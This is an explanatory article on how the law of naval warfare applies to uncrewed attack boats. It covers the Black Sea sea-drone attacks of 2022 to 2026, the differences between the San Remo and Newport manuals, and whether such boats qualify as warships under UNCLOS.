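# How the Law of Naval Warfare Applies to Uncrewed Attack Boats

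## The law of war at sea and the boats in question

An uncrewed attack boat is an armed surface craft with nobody aboard. An operator steers it over a radio or satellite link, software steers it, or the two share the steering. Navies usually call it an "unmanned surface vessel" (USV), while newspapers prefer "sea drone" or "naval drone". Ukraine and, to a lesser extent, Russia have used such boats in combat at sea since 2022. Software is taking over more of the steering, target recognition and attack.

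The law of naval warfare governs which ships a state at war may attack or seize, in which waters, and what care it owes to people who take no part in the fighting. States made most of these rules when every warship had a crew, and a boat without one fits them awkwardly. Lawyers disagree on whether it is a warship, a support vessel or simply a weapon. Scholars even debate whether it counts as a vessel. *Uncrewed and Autonomous Systems*, from Global ECCO, an education programme at the US Naval Postgraduate School, puts this debate first because the freedom to navigate depends on the answer.

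### Who is aboard and who decides

Talk of "drones" tends to confuse whether anyone is aboard with who or what decides to attack. When a sailor ashore steers an uncrewed boat by camera until it hits a hull, a person still makes every decision. A minelayer with a full crew can drop contact mines across a channel, but once the mines are in the water, no person chooses which hull sets them off. Weapons that strike without a human decision at the moment of impact are not new at sea, and governments were already regulating "automatic submarine contact mines" in 1907.

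The missing crew and the software's share in the decision to attack also raise different legal questions. The missing crew mainly affects how the law classifies the boat, since the legal definition of a warship mentions a crew. How much of the decision is left to software matters mainly for the conduct of the attack, because the rules on choosing targets and sparing civilians apply to the people who plan, decide on or execute it.

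Three terms describe how far a person takes part in that decision. With a human in the loop, a person makes each decision to attack. For example, an operator sees a patrol ship on the screen, identifies it and steers the boat into it. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can veto. The software might hold the boat on course for a ship over the last kilometre while the operator follows the video and can turn the boat away. With a human out of the loop, nobody takes part once the system is running, as when a boat travels to a stretch of sea, searches it with cameras and rams the first ship that matches its stored images.

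These terms describe a phase of an attack better than they describe a boat. The same boat may cross open water under remote control, then switch to software for the final run, and if jamming cuts the link, nobody can stop it. An operator who is supposed to be on the loop is in practice out of it if the video has frozen.

### Belligerent rights and the end of privateering

Belligerent rights are the powers that a state at war may use at sea. They include attack, blockade, capture, and visit and search, which means stopping a merchant ship to check its papers and cargo. Abby Zeith, a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), describes how these rights traditionally worked in *Waging warfare at sea* (2026). A belligerent's warships could capture enemy civilian ships, but they could seize a neutral ship only for cause, such as carrying contraband or running a blockade.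 A prize court in the captor's country then examined the case, and if it condemned the ship, the captor kept it.

These powers are large, and some apply to ships whose countries have no part in the war. Yet for centuries governments gave them to privateers, which were privately owned ships with a state licence to take enemy merchant ships for profit. The Paris Declaration of 1856 abolished the practice. Wolff Heintschel von Heinegg, a German professor of international law, explains the reason in the Lieber Institute's *In Honor of Yoram Dinstein*, part of a series from a law-of-war centre at the US military academy, West Point. The entrepreneurs who ran privateers regularly hired criminals as crew, and the states behind the Declaration did not want such people to hold belligerent rights. On his account, those states cared about military discipline. The 1907 convention on turning merchant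 ships into warships reflects the same concern, as does Article 29 of the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS), which defines a warship by its marks, commissioned officer and disciplined crew.

This history produced the rule that only warships may exercise belligerent rights in a war between states. Cynthia Parmley and Raul Pedrozo of the US Naval War College state it that way in the Lieber Institute's *New Edition of The Commander's Handbook on the Law of Naval Operations* (2022). The Declaration bans privateering but does not list who may attack, so states and writers inferred the monopoly of warships from it, from the later conventions and from practice. The purpose of the ban therefore matters when an armed boat has no crew. An operator ashore might satisfy that purpose if it was state command and discipline, but could not satisfy the words about a crew if they mean people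 on board.

### A law in pieces

No single treaty covers war at sea, and specialists divide the subject differently. Smit and Thynne, two ICRC legal advisers writing in October 2025, count three bodies of law: humanitarian law as it applies at sea, the law of neutrality, and prize law, which governs capture. McLaughlin (2025), in *Some current (and enduring) challenges in the application and interpretation*, adds the law of the sea as a fourth, while Smit and Thynne treat it as an outside body of rules on which naval warfare law draws. The difference reflects uncertainty about how far peacetime rules on navigation and coastal zones continue to apply in war.

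The treaties on naval warfare mostly date from around 1907, when a conference at The Hague produced eight conventions on naval matters, including mines, bombardment from the sea, limits on capture, the conversion of merchant ships into warships, and neutrality. The London Declaration of 1909 was meant as a fuller code, but no state ratified it. According to Zeith, the last treaty devoted solely to naval hostilities is a 1936 protocol on submarine warfare. Later treaties deal with the victims of war, war in general, or the sea in peacetime.

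The Second Geneva Convention of 1949 protects wounded, sick and shipwrecked members of armed forces at sea, and it is the only treaty specifically on naval conflict that every state has ratified. Additional Protocol I of 1977 sets out the modern rules on targeting, precautions and the review of new weapons, though states and scholars dispute how far its targeting rules apply to fighting that harms nobody on land. UNCLOS divides the sea into zones and gives the standard definition of a warship. The United States has not joined UNCLOS, but since 1983 it has treated it as customary law, except for the parts on seabed mining and compulsory dispute settlement.

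Custom is the other half of the law. It is what states consistently do in the belief that the law requires it, and it binds even states that never signed the treaty in question. Its content is hard to establish because there have been few naval wars since 1945, so lawyers rely on cases from the world wars and earlier. Knowledge of the law also fades between wars. McLaughlin, a professor at the University of Wollongong, quotes the English lawyer Thomas Baty's description of the world at the time of the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05 as "an ignorant world, which had forgotten its rights", and suspects that the world may be in a similar state now.

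McLaughlin also explains that a commander at sea decides whether to use lethal force based on the status of the ship or aircraft, which the people aboard generally share. On land, the commander asks whether the person is a soldier or a civilian. The naval approach suits a boat with nobody aboard in one way, since whether the boat may be attacked never depended on its crew. But it leaves a gap because the operator is in a building or on another ship, and the boat's status does not automatically cover anyone there.

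None of these treaties mentions a boat without a crew, but that doesn't leave such boats unregulated. The International Institute of Humanitarian Law's *San Remo Manual on International Law Applicable to Armed Conflicts at Sea* (1994) includes an old safeguard under which civilians and combatants remain protected by custom, the principles of humanity and the public conscience in cases that no agreement covers. It also restates the rule that a party's choice of methods and means of warfare "is not unlimited".

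### Three manuals

Because the treaties are old and customary law is hard to determine, lawyers often turn to manuals in which experts list the rules one by one. Courts and governments may rely on a manual as evidence of the law where it describes the law correctly, but the manual itself is not binding.

The San Remo Manual is named after the Italian town where the institute has its seat. The Falklands and Iran–Iraq wars had raised new questions about civilian ships, blockades and exclusion zones. According to the ICRC's history of the subject, governments considered no major new naval treaty, but experts and senior officials from 24 countries met several times between 1987 and 1994 to draft the manual, which they modelled on one that scholars had drawn up at Oxford in 1913. Partly for humanitarian reasons, they wanted to join the old naval rules to the Geneva Conventions and Additional Protocol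 I, and in doing so they developed the law in places as well as recording it.

The University of Adelaide's *Update to the San Remo Manual* says that many national military manuals cite the San Remo Manual or reproduce large parts of it, but that its text is at times unclear or contradicts itself. For example, paragraph 110 forbids auxiliaries, the support vessels that armed forces own or control, to attack while flying a false flag. Heintschel von Heinegg points out that this makes little sense, because auxiliaries have no right to attack under any flag. Martin Fink suggests in *The ever-existing "crisis" of the law of naval warfare* (2022) that the manual solved so much of the states' problem that they lost the incentive to make new treaties.

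The Newport Manual is a deliberate rival to the San Remo Manual. Some members of the group revising the San Remo Manual, including Heintschel von Heinegg, were unhappy with its slow pace and the tight limits on changing the rules, so they left to write their own book. The nine authors came from Australia, Germany, India, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the Stockton Center for International Law at the US Naval War College in Newport, Rhode Island, published their work in 2023. In Defense One (2023), they described it as the first attempt since 1955 to restate the law of naval warfare purely as it is, leaving out what it should or might become. Four of them edited *The Newport Manual on the Law of Naval Warfare, Second Edition*, which followed in 2025 after a workshop with some forty participants.

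James Kraska, who co-wrote the Newport Manual, openly gives it a further purpose in the Lieber Institute's *A Map to the Second Edition of the Newport Manual* (2025), that of "synchronizing legal policy" among the US Navy, NATO forces, Japan, Australia, South Korea, the Philippines and other allies. Mantı's outside assessment, *The Newport Manual on the Law of Naval Warfare* (2025), describes the manual as current and useful to navies but neither a treaty nor an official code. It also finds that the practice and needs of influential maritime powers shaped most of the manual. This qualifies the manual's promise to record only existing law, because custom comes from the practice of states, and an author who looks mainly at large navies will find only the custom they follow.

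The two manuals differ, for example, on blockade. Under the San Remo Manual, a blockade is unlawful if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. The Newport Manual omits this rule, on the view that it is not part of customary law.

Unlike both, *The Commander's Handbook on the Law of Naval Operations* is an official publication, which the US Navy, Marine Corps and Coast Guard issue jointly for their own commanders. It dates back to 1900, and the March 2022 edition added material on uncrewed and autonomous systems. It is strong evidence of what the United States takes the law to be, but it does not bind other countries. Parmley and Pedrozo explain that even for American officers it gives general guidance and does not replace orders from above or a military lawyer's advice. *The US is Trying to Unilaterally Shape the International Rules*, a commentary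 from SCSPI, a Chinese research group that follows the South China Sea, accuses the drafters of defining contested terms, including those on uncrewed systems, to American advantage.

These three books are not fully independent of one another. The Stockton Center updated the Handbook and published the Newport Manual, and Pedrozo worked on both. The 1955 text that the Newport Manual refers back to was an earlier version of the Handbook. When these two agree about uncrewed boats, their agreement is therefore closer to one opinion than two. Agreement between either of them and the San Remo Manual carries more weight, and where either differs from the San Remo Manual, the law is probably unsettled.

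### The revision of the San Remo Manual

A small group of experts began revising the San Remo Manual in 2019, but the pandemic and a shortage of money slowed them down. Heintschel von Heinegg recalls that at an early online session, organised from Canberra, there was considerable opposition to counting certain uncrewed systems as warships.

The International Institute of Humanitarian Law's *Launching the drafting phase of the Project*, a statement of 16 December 2024, announced a new structure for the work. Fausto Pocar, the institute's honorary president, continued to chair the steering committee, which gained members from the ICRC and the Norwegian Red Cross. Laurent Gisel of the ICRC took charge of a new drafting committee, whose main task is to write the commentary accompanying the rules. The institute hoped to finish in 2027 and to consult states during the work and at the end.

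The first expert meeting of this phase took place in San Remo in the first week of September 2025. A Royal Navy lawyer attended, and the UK government's *Status of the Protocols Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 1949* (2026) briefly describes the meeting. The experts reviewed an initial set of the existing rules and amended draft proposals at the meeting, so both the rules and the commentary are open to change. In May 2026 the British government expected the next meeting to be held in Singapore later that year. The 1994 text remains in use. Outside groups are pressing for an update, including the International Maritime Rescue Federation (IMRF), which wants the new version to cover uncrewed systems and long-range targeting.

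A separate process produced the Global IHL Initiative's *Naval warfare Outcome Document* (September 2026), which gathers the results of consultations among states that Egypt, Indonesia and the ICRC chaired together. ("IHL" stands for international humanitarian law, another name for the law of armed conflict.) The document offers guidance on carrying out existing obligations and disclaims any intent to create new ones. On blockade, it adopts the San Remo Manual's test of excessive civilian harm, which the Newport Manual rejects. This does not settle the dispute, but it suggests that the Newport Manual's reading of customary law has less support outside the large navies than within them.

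According to the Centre for International Law's *AI Manual Workshop* (2026), experts met in Singapore in April 2026 to work on another manual, the *West Point Manual* on artificial intelligence in warfare. Their topics included decision-making and accountability. If they complete it, this manual will cover the software in an attack boat, while two other expert manuals cover the hull.

### The same rules for both sides

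International law separates the right to start a war from the rules for fighting one. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 broke the ban on force in the UN Charter, as the UN General Assembly declared the following month. The law of naval warfare nonetheless gives Russia and Ukraine the same rights and duties. Under paragraph 6 of the San Remo Manual, the rules apply equally to all parties, whoever is responsible for the outbreak of the conflict, and a new footnote in the second edition of the Newport Manual applies this principle to Russia and Ukraine by name. The U.S. Navy's 1955 manual, *Law of Naval Warfare*, already described the customary rules as "binding on all belligerents". Equal application is necessary in practice because each side in a war calls the other the aggressor, and if the aggressor lost the protection of the rules, neither side would keep them.

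The San Remo Manual slightly blurs the line between the law of self-defence and the rules for fighting. Its paragraphs 4 and 5 say that a state's conduct of hostilities should not exceed the force it needs to repel an armed attack and restore its security. Heintschel von Heinegg calls these the manual's most confusing provisions and traces them to British policy in the 1980s. In 1982 Britain relied on self-defence to declare a zone around the Falkland Islands in which it would treat any unauthorised ship or aircraft, including civilian ones, as hostile. During the Iran–Iraq war it argued that neither side could stop and search merchant ships, because self-defence did not require it. Britain thus used the same doctrine first to widen the rights of a state at war and later to narrow them. The Newport Manual rejects any such adjustment, and Heintschel von Heinegg expects the paragraphs to be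 dropped from the revised San Remo Manual.

If the law of war applies equally to both sides, a Ukrainian boat's attack on a Russian ship must meet the same tests of target, place and precaution as a Russian boat's attack on a Ukrainian ship. Russia's responsibility for the invasion is a separate wrong that doesn't make Ukrainian attacks lawful or Russian attacks unlawful under the rules for fighting. Who began the war can matter more for third countries. If the UN Security Council, acting under its binding powers, names one party as the unlawful attacker, then under the San Remo Manual neutral states may help the victim and may give the attacker only humanitarian aid. Russia, as a permanent member, can veto any such finding.

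## Uncrewed attack boats in the Black Sea war, 2022 to 2026

Ukraine turned to uncrewed boats because it had lost most of its warships within ten days of the invasion. Russia captured or sank some, and the Ukrainians scuttled others, including the frigate *Hetman Sahaidachny*. *Timeline of Ukraine Invasion*, on the naval analyst H I Sutton's website Covert Shores, dates the start of work on armed boats to May 2022, a month after two Ukrainian missiles sank the Russian flagship *Moskva*. According to the site's *Overview Of Ukrainian Maritime Drones (USVs) Of The Russo-Ukrainian War*, four engineers were told to "do something with enemy fleet". Their first prototype was a six-metre fishing-boat hull, cut down to sit lower in the water.

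Most of what is public about the attacks that followed comes from the two sides. Ukrainian services release video of their successes, and the Russian Defence Ministry releases counts of boats destroyed. Early claims were sometimes badly wrong. In March 2022 Ukrainian rockets were said to have sunk the patrol ship *Vasily Bykov* off Odesa, but in August 2023 its crew stopped and boarded a freighter bound for Ukraine. Covert Shores calls such reports "wishful sinkings". A claim is more credible when a satellite image, a bystander's video or the other side's behaviour supports it.

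### Kinds of boat and the services that run them

Ukraine's best-known attack boats are one-way explosive craft, which Covert Shores compares to a torpedo running on the surface. The Magura V5, a typical example, is 5.5 metres long, rises half a metre above the water and can carry 320 kilograms. The charge explodes when the bow strikes the target.

Other boats carry guns, rockets or missiles and can return afterwards. Some Sea Babies have launchers for six 122-millimetre rockets. The Magura V7 can carry two anti-aircraft missiles, and the Sargan-3000 can carry a machine gun in a remote weapon station, a turret that an operator aims from a distance. In October 2025, *Ukraine unveils upgraded sea drone for Black Sea strike missions* (Lukatsky and Gatopoulos, 2025) reported on a demonstration of rocket and machine-gun versions of the Sea Baby. It included a Ukrainian general's statement that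 the Sea Baby had developed from a single-use strike craft into a reusable one.

Other boats carry small aerial drones. In December 2024, the commander of the Ukrainian Navy showed one with a hangar for at least four quadcopters. Such a boat does not need to go near its target because the drones carry out the attack.

How the law applies depends on the boat's function. A boat that destroys itself on impact resembles a munition, one that fires and returns resembles a small fighting ship, and a drone carrier launches aircraft that make the attack. But a boat's type does not always determine its function. The Katran X3 has both aerial drones and a ramming charge, and a Sea Baby could fire rockets to suppress a ship's defences before ramming it. A lawyer would have to ask what a particular boat carried on the day and what its operator did with it.

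Three Ukrainian services run most of the boats. The Security Service (SBU), a state security agency, has the Sea Baby and the Mamai. The Defence Ministry's Main Intelligence Directorate (HUR or GUR) has the Maguras. The Navy, whose main attack boat in 2026 is the Sargan-3000, started last. Zablotskyi, a naval expert at the Ukrainian outlet Defence Express, traces the first specialised units to the SBU and HUR's Group 13, and dates the Navy's own unit, the 385th Separate Brigade, to August 2023. President Zelensky honoured the brigade that month, and Naval News' *World's First Specialized Explosive Naval Drone Unit Formed In Ukraine* describes it as unique in the world. On a smaller scale, the Barracuda river boat supports the marines, and a Katran X1 has appeared with the badge of the Russian Volunteer Corps, a unit of Ukraine's forces. The service that runs a boat matters legally because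 the treaty definition of a warship requires the ship to belong to the armed forces.

### Sevastopol and the Crimean Bridge

On 21 September 2022 an explosive boat washed up on a beach outside Sevastopol, the main base of Russia's Black Sea Fleet in occupied Crimea. Russian forces blew it up but seem to have changed little in response. On 29 October Ukraine attacked the harbour with boats and aerial drones. Several Magura V3 boats entered the harbour and hit the minesweeper *Ivan Golubets* and the frigate *Admiral Makarov*, neither of which sank.

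*Uncrewed Platforms Have Been Critical to Ukraine's Success in the Black Sea*, from the British defence institute RUSI, treats the raid as the possible start of a new era in naval warfare. *From technology to law*, an academic article on the legal status of sea drones, is more cautious, saying only that both ships were reportedly damaged. The damage to the ships is less certain than the effect on the fleet, which withdrew into its bases and began to strengthen their defences. Three weeks later a boat reached Novorossiysk, on Russia's own coast. It did no significant damage but showed how far the boats could travel.

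These raids depended on SpaceX's Starlink satellite network. In early February 2023 SpaceX said it would stop Ukraine from using Starlink for long-range drones. According to Covert Shores, this may have kept the explosive boats away from Crimea until Ukraine found an alternative.

On 17 July 2023 the SBU sent boats against the Crimean Bridge, also called the Kerch Bridge, which carries road and rail traffic between Russia and Crimea, and seriously damaged both spans of the road bridge. The public had not heard of the Sea Baby before this attack, according to Covert Shores' *Ukraine Sea Baby USV*. The physical evidence of the attack is unusually good, because Russia had to repair the bridge in public view and from August sank barges beside it as a barrier. Before and after the attack, two Russian navy landing ships were ferrying civilian traffic across the strait, within reach of the boats.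 The SBU told Lukatsky and Gatopoulos that it had since attacked the bridge repeatedly, most recently its underwater supports, to make it useless for heavy military transport.

Ships under way were harder to hit. Covert Shores records these attacks on Russian naval vessels in 2023, after the raids on harbours:

| Date in 2023 | Target | Boats | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 May | Intelligence ship *Ivan Khurs* | Three | One came close; the attack failed |
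| 11 June | Intelligence ship *Priazovye* | Possibly six | Failed; Russian sources reported all boats destroyed |
| 25 July | Patrol ship *Sergey Kotov* | Two | Failed |
| 1 August | *Sergey Kotov* and *Vasily Bykov* | Three | Russia reported the attack; no known hit |
| 3–4 August | Landing ship *Olenegorsky Gornyak*, outside Novorossiysk | SBU Mamai | Major damage; the ship reached port under tow |
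| 14 September | Missile corvette *Samum* | SBU Sea Baby and Mamai | The boats laid mines, and the ship sailed over them |
| 27 October | Minesweeper *Vladimir Kozitsky*, Sevastopol Bay | SBU Sea Baby, by later attribution | An explosion destroyed the ship |
| 10 November | Two landing craft at Chornomorske, Crimea | HUR boats | Both hit |

The SBU also struck the tanker *Sig* in August, the first of several attacks on merchant shipping. Early accounts said experimental half-submerged boats had rammed the corvette *Samum*, but it later emerged that SBU boats had laid mines on the seabed. The correction matters legally because minelaying has its own rules, which do not cover ramming.

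### Three sinkings in five weeks

In early 2024 HUR's boats sank three Russian ships off Crimea, and *From technology to law* names the Magura V5 as the type used each time. The missile corvette *Ivanovets* sank on 31 January near Lake Donuzlav, in western Crimea. HUR claimed six direct hits on the hull, according to DefenseMirror's *Development Trends in Unmanned Surface Vessels*. On 14 February, boats sank the landing ship *Tsezar Kunikov* off the southern coast. On 4 March, they attacked the patrol ship *Sergey Kotov* in the southern approaches to the Crimean Bridge, and it sank the next day. It had survived two attacks the previous summer, and Russia had credited it with destroying five boats in a single night that September.

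HUR claimed the sinkings, and Covert Shores lists all three ships as sunk, with pictures of the attacks on the first two. The *Sergey Kotov* sinking also has slight support from a source outside the war. The crew of a merchant ship, the *Ella*, had seen four uncrewed boats in the Black Sea the day before, probably the same group. The day after the *Tsezar Kunikov* sank, reports appeared that Russia had removed the fleet's commander, Admiral Viktor Sokolov, which is consistent with a serious loss but does not prove one. The chronology gives no casualties for any of the three ships, so it does not show how their crews were treated.

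By October 2025, the SBU had claimed successful sea-drone attacks on 11 Russian vessels, including frigates and missile carriers. It said the attacks had forced the fleet to move its main base from Sevastopol to Novorossiysk. The figure does not separate ships sunk from ships damaged.

### Aircraft shot down from boats

Russia had been using helicopters and jets to hunt the boats, and Ukraine responded by arming some boats with anti-aircraft missiles. Forces News reports that Ukraine first used the Magura V5 against aircraft at New Year 2025, targeting a Mi-8 transport helicopter. StrategyPage's *Surface Forces* reports that a Magura shot down one Mi-8 with R-73s, heat-seeking missiles designed for fighter aircraft, and damaged another.

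Accounts of the fighters lost in May 2025 differ. StrategyPage, which is not a strong source, reports that a Magura V7 shot down two Su-30s with two missiles. *From technology to law* also names the V7 but mentions one Su-30SM. Covert Shores attributes the loss of an Su-30 west of Crimea on 3 May to a different boat, an SBU Sea Wolf, but marks the identification as unconfirmed. There may have been two aircraft and two boats. It seems fairly safe to say that a boat shot down at least one Su-30, but the number of aircraft, the type of boat and the service that operated it are uncertain. Not knowing the service is the biggest difficulty for a legal assessment, because HUR belongs to the Defence Ministry and the SBU does not.

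### *Izumrud* and Sochi

On 14 July 2026 the Ukrainian Navy announced that a Sargan-3000 had sunk the Russian patrol ship *Izumrud*. BlackSeaNews' *ВМС потопили корабель РФ, який 2018 року брав участь у нападі* reported that not all of the crew survived, and recalled the ship's part in a Russian attack on Ukrainian sailors in the Kerch Strait in 2018. 24 Канал's *Військово-морські сили ЗСУ потопили прикордонний корабель ФСБ Росії "Ізумруд"* (2026) placed the attack near Novorossiysk and noted that the ship belonged to the border service of the FSB, Russia's domestic security agency. According to DonPress' *В ВМС показали, что осталось от российского корабля после удара* (2026), the Navy then released a satellite image that it said confirmed the ship's destruction at the quay wall. The image is better evidence than the announcement, but both came from the attacker. Whether Ukraine could lawfully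 attack the ship in 2026 does not depend on its conduct in 2018, but might depend on its ownership, because it belonged to a border guard rather than a navy.

The boats reached Sochi, a seaside resort and small commercial port, on 3 September. Altman (2026), in *Ukrainian Sea Drones Strike Russian Black Sea Resort Town Of Sochi*, called it the first strike by such boats on the town. The target was the *Nefrit*, a Russian-flagged offshore support vessel. According to The Maritime Executive's *30 Reported Injured in USV Attack on Port of Sochi*, one boat got through and damaged the ship's port side, while a second blew up short of it, probably under defensive fire. Part of this account does not depend on either government, because The Moscow Times' *Украина атаковала порт Сочи морскими дронами* (2026) described an eyewitness video in which a boat runs along the quay under fire and explodes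 beside the ship.

The Ukrainian Navy claimed responsibility for the strike, according to BlackSeaNews' *Український морський дрон уразив судно під прапором РФ у порту Сочі*. It said the *Nefrit* had supported oil and gas operations, carried cargo and staff, and done underwater technical work, and called this direct support for Russia's war economy. That argument is mostly economic, and it is legally disputed whether such an argument can justify attacking a ship.

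Six days later, at about 9 p.m. on 9 September, explosions hit the Sochi waterfront during a pop concert. Regional officials counted 28 injured, including two children, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian sea drones strike Sochi waterfront, injuring nearly 30* (2026). Witnesses said people watched calmly until the blasts came close, then ran but had nowhere to shelter. Russian investigators opened a terrorism case and alleged that Ukraine had "deliberately" targeted the resort.

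As of the following day, Ukraine had not claimed the attack. Analysts working from public footage placed one apparent blast on the beach in front of a hotel, roughly 900 metres from the commercial port. Air defences were firing at the time, which The Maritime Executive took as a sign that the attack also involved aerial drones. A boat may have gone astray on its way to the port, been stopped near the beach by Russian fire, or been sent to the beach on purpose. The footage does not establish which. Intent matters because a deliberate attack on civilians is a war crime, while for an attack on the port that missed, the issue would be the care taken beforehand.

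### Russia's boats

Russia used its own explosive boat as early as 10 February 2023, against the bridge at Zatoka, south of Odesa, but then fell behind Ukraine. ASPI Strategist's *Copying Ukraine, Russia has begun using uncrewed boats at sea*, from an Australian policy institute, quotes the analyst Bendett on a likely reason: Ukraine had few naval targets worth attacking.

The Orcan, also called the Zefir or Zafir, is the boat that Russia now uses most visibly. It began as a training aid, and in August 2024 Russian drone pilots were practising against it as a stand-in for Ukrainian boats. An improved version appeared in July 2025 with a larger bow, probably for a ramming charge, and Covert Shores' *Overview Of Russian Maritime Drones (USVs) Of The Russo-Ukrainian War* likens it to Ukraine's Magura V3. Russia has also shown the Murena 300S, which appeared before President Putin in September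 2024 with dummy torpedoes and what looked like a Starlink antenna, and the Katran, a three-hulled boat with a machine gun. According to Bendett, the Russian navy is also considering using boats to carry drones, missiles and rockets for attacks on Ukrainian boats and military sites on shore.

By September 2026 Russian attacks with uncrewed boats were becoming more frequent, mainly against Odesa. *World's First Naval Drone Duel Results In Ukrainian Success* (Sutton, 2026) called them a growing threat to Ukrainian ports and naval vessels. The boats start from Chornomorske and from a new base on Lake Donuzlav, with shelters dug into the shore. They work closely with long-range Geran-type aerial drones, which carry cameras and can relay the boats' radio signals. The person directing an attack may therefore be watching the target from the air as well as from the boat.

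### Boat against boat

On 12 September 2026 the Ukrainian Navy published video of a Sargan-3000 uncrewed boat using a 12.7-millimetre machine gun to sink a Russian one, an improved Orcan. It was the first time one uncrewed boat had destroyed another in combat. Sutton identified the Russian type from the footage and reported that the Navy had acted on intelligence from HUR. Nobody has published the location, but Sutton guesses it was between Odesa and Crimea. He dates the fight to 12 September, while other reports say early September.

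*The first USV duel* (2026), from the defence site Warsight, leaves open whether the video shows an unscripted clash or an opportunity that the Ukrainians exploited. Only the Ukrainian side of the encounter is on film. The Russian boat probably carried only a ramming charge and may well have been unable to shoot back.

The Navy reported a second fight on 16 November. Militarnyi's *Sargan 3000 Naval Drone Destroys Second Russian USV Using RWS* (2026) describes a night chase in which the Ukrainian boat disabled the Russian one and then destroyed it. A still in *The drone boat type that sank Russian patrol ship Izumrud* (Zoria, 2026) shows that an aerial drone filmed the approach. This account also rests on the Navy's own video. Neither fight left survivors to rescue, because the boats were uncrewed.

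### Gaps in the public record

Nobody outside the two militaries can calculate how often the boats succeed. Ukraine has little reason to publish its failures, and Russian totals are hard to check. In September 2023, Russia's Defence Ministry said two patrol ships and naval aircraft had destroyed 11 boats that were attacking a tanker and an arms transport, but there is no independent count to compare with that figure.

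A boat's owner may be unclear even after the boat is captured or wrecked. In April 2024 an armed boat was found capsized in Romanian waters. It had an American-built hull and the warhead of a Styx anti-ship missile. Covert Shores considers it most likely Ukrainian, but no one has formally attributed it. Names are not much help either, because both sides have a boat called Katran, and Russia exhibited a Sargan in 2023 while Ukraine has a Sargan-3000. The Ukrainian Sargan is also called Seawolf, which is close to the name of the boat that a different service supposedly used to shoot down an Su-30.

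The public accounts also leave out what orders the operators received, what they could see in the last seconds and whether the link held. Those details would decide many of the legal questions about Sochi. The legal status Ukraine gives its boats is also unclear. Ukrainian statements call the Maguras "naval drones", "maritime strike drones" or "weapons", and *From technology to law* found no public evidence that Ukraine has classified them as warships or even registered them as ships.

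## Can a boat with no one aboard be a warship?

Under Article 29 of UNCLOS, a warship is a ship that belongs to a state's armed forces and bears the outward marks of its nationality. It must also be under the command of a commissioned officer whose name is on the service list, and "manned by a crew which is under regular armed forces discipline". Schmitt and Goddard (2017), in *International law and the military use of unmanned maritime systems*, regard these conditions as customary law, and the San Remo Manual repeats them. Lawyers agree on the conditions but disagree on whether "command" and "manned" require the officer and crew to be aboard.

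### A definition made for merchant ships

After the ban on privateering, navies still wanted to arm merchant ships in wartime, and other countries needed a way to tell these ships from privateers. To make this distinction, Hague Convention VII of 1907 required a converted ship to be under the authority of the state whose flag it flew, carry the marks of a warship, and have a commissioned commander and a crew under military discipline. Nasu and Letts (2020), in *The Legal Characterization of Lethal Autonomous Maritime Systems*, point out that such a ship gained all the rights of a warship but came under the restrictions that neutral states place on warships.

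These conditions later became the general definition of a warship. In a 1956 commentary quoted by Marine Technology News, the International Law Commission, a UN body that drafts treaties, said it had based its definition on Articles 3 and 4 of the 1907 convention. States adopted the definition in the 1958 Geneva Convention on the High Seas and carried it over into UNCLOS in 1982.

Article 4 of the 1907 convention required only that the crew be subject to military discipline, whereas UNCLOS requires a ship to be "manned by" such a crew. Lawyers who think a remote crew is enough can argue that discipline was always the purpose of the rule. Their opponents can answer that the drafters of the later treaties chose a verb that normally means putting people on a ship.

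### Ship, armed forces and national marks

UNCLOS does not define a ship, and other treaties define it for their own purposes. The 1973 convention on pollution from ships aims to limit pollution as far as possible, so it covers "a vessel of any type whatsoever operating in the marine environment", which includes an attack boat. The collision regulations apply to craft that are used, or could be used, for transport on water. Schmitt and Goddard think this definition leaves out some uncrewed craft. Imura, in *Unmanned Maritime Systems and Warships*, reads it more broadly, because even an uncrewed craft carries a payload.

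Uncrewed boats are harder to fit within UNCLOS itself. Article 94 requires a flag state to put each of its ships in the charge of a qualified master and officers, with a crew "appropriate in qualification and numbers". Schmitt and Goddard infer that the treaty assumes people on board, but consider any firm conclusion premature. In *The Unresolved Legal Status of Maritime Drones* (2024), published by RSIS, a Singapore school of international studies, Mei Ching Liu reads Article 94 as plainly requiring a crew, which a drone does not have. Liu adds that a single status for all surface drones makes little sense because they range from about one metre to more than fifty metres in length.

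One reply is that the "appropriate" number of crew may be zero if the ship can sail safely without anyone aboard. Imura, a legal adviser in Japan's navy, borrows this argument from the law on safety at sea and adds that the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, already treats crewless merchant vessels as ships. *The Warship's Remote Operator* (Cheema and Sarandinaki, 2024) lists the points that an IMO working group set out in April 2023. Every autonomous ship should have a human master, who need not be aboard and may be responsible for several ships at once but must always have the means to intervene. That last condition supports the case for a remotely operated boat more than for one that nobody can contact after launch. But the IMO's work concerns safety and the environment, and Nasu and Letts see it as only early evidence of what states accept.

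A seagoing attack boat is probably a ship, whoever or whatever steers it. *From technology to law* agrees, since none of the treaty definitions depends on who makes the decisions. The article later denies that the boats are warships, but that objection does not rely on a narrow definition of a ship.

A warship must belong to a state's armed forces, and this requirement is the same for remote-controlled and autonomous boats. The boat need not belong to a navy, because the commentary to the San Remo Manual also counts coast guard vessels that are part of the armed forces. It is unclear whether the state must own the boat or whether control is enough. A Ukrainian Navy Sargan-3000 meets this requirement either way, but boats that a security service operates raise a separate problem about their operators.

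The law also does not prevent an uncrewed boat from bearing national marks. It can fly a naval ensign, and Imura suggests painting marks on underwater craft, which cannot fly one. In practice, a Magura V5 sits low in the water and depends on not being noticed, so it has little room for an ensign and its operators have little reason to want a large one. Article 29 sets no minimum size, but a mark that nobody can see until the boat strikes would do little to help other ships identify its nationality.

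### An officer in command

No treaty defines command. *From technology to law* examines military and everyday definitions and finds none that requires the commander to be aboard the ship. It therefore accepts that an operator ashore can be in command, either by steering the boat or by watching it with the power to veto its actions. Schmitt and Goddard are less comfortable with this, writing that one would have to "stretch the notion of command" to cover remote control. Cheema and Sarandinaki, two US Navy lawyers, reply that there is good reason to stretch it.

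The officer in command does not have to be the person at the controls. On a crewed ship a sailor steers while the captain commands, and a control room could work the same way, with an enlisted operator at the screen and a commissioned officer in charge. The remote boat can meet this condition fairly easily if the armed forces organise its crew as they would a ship's.

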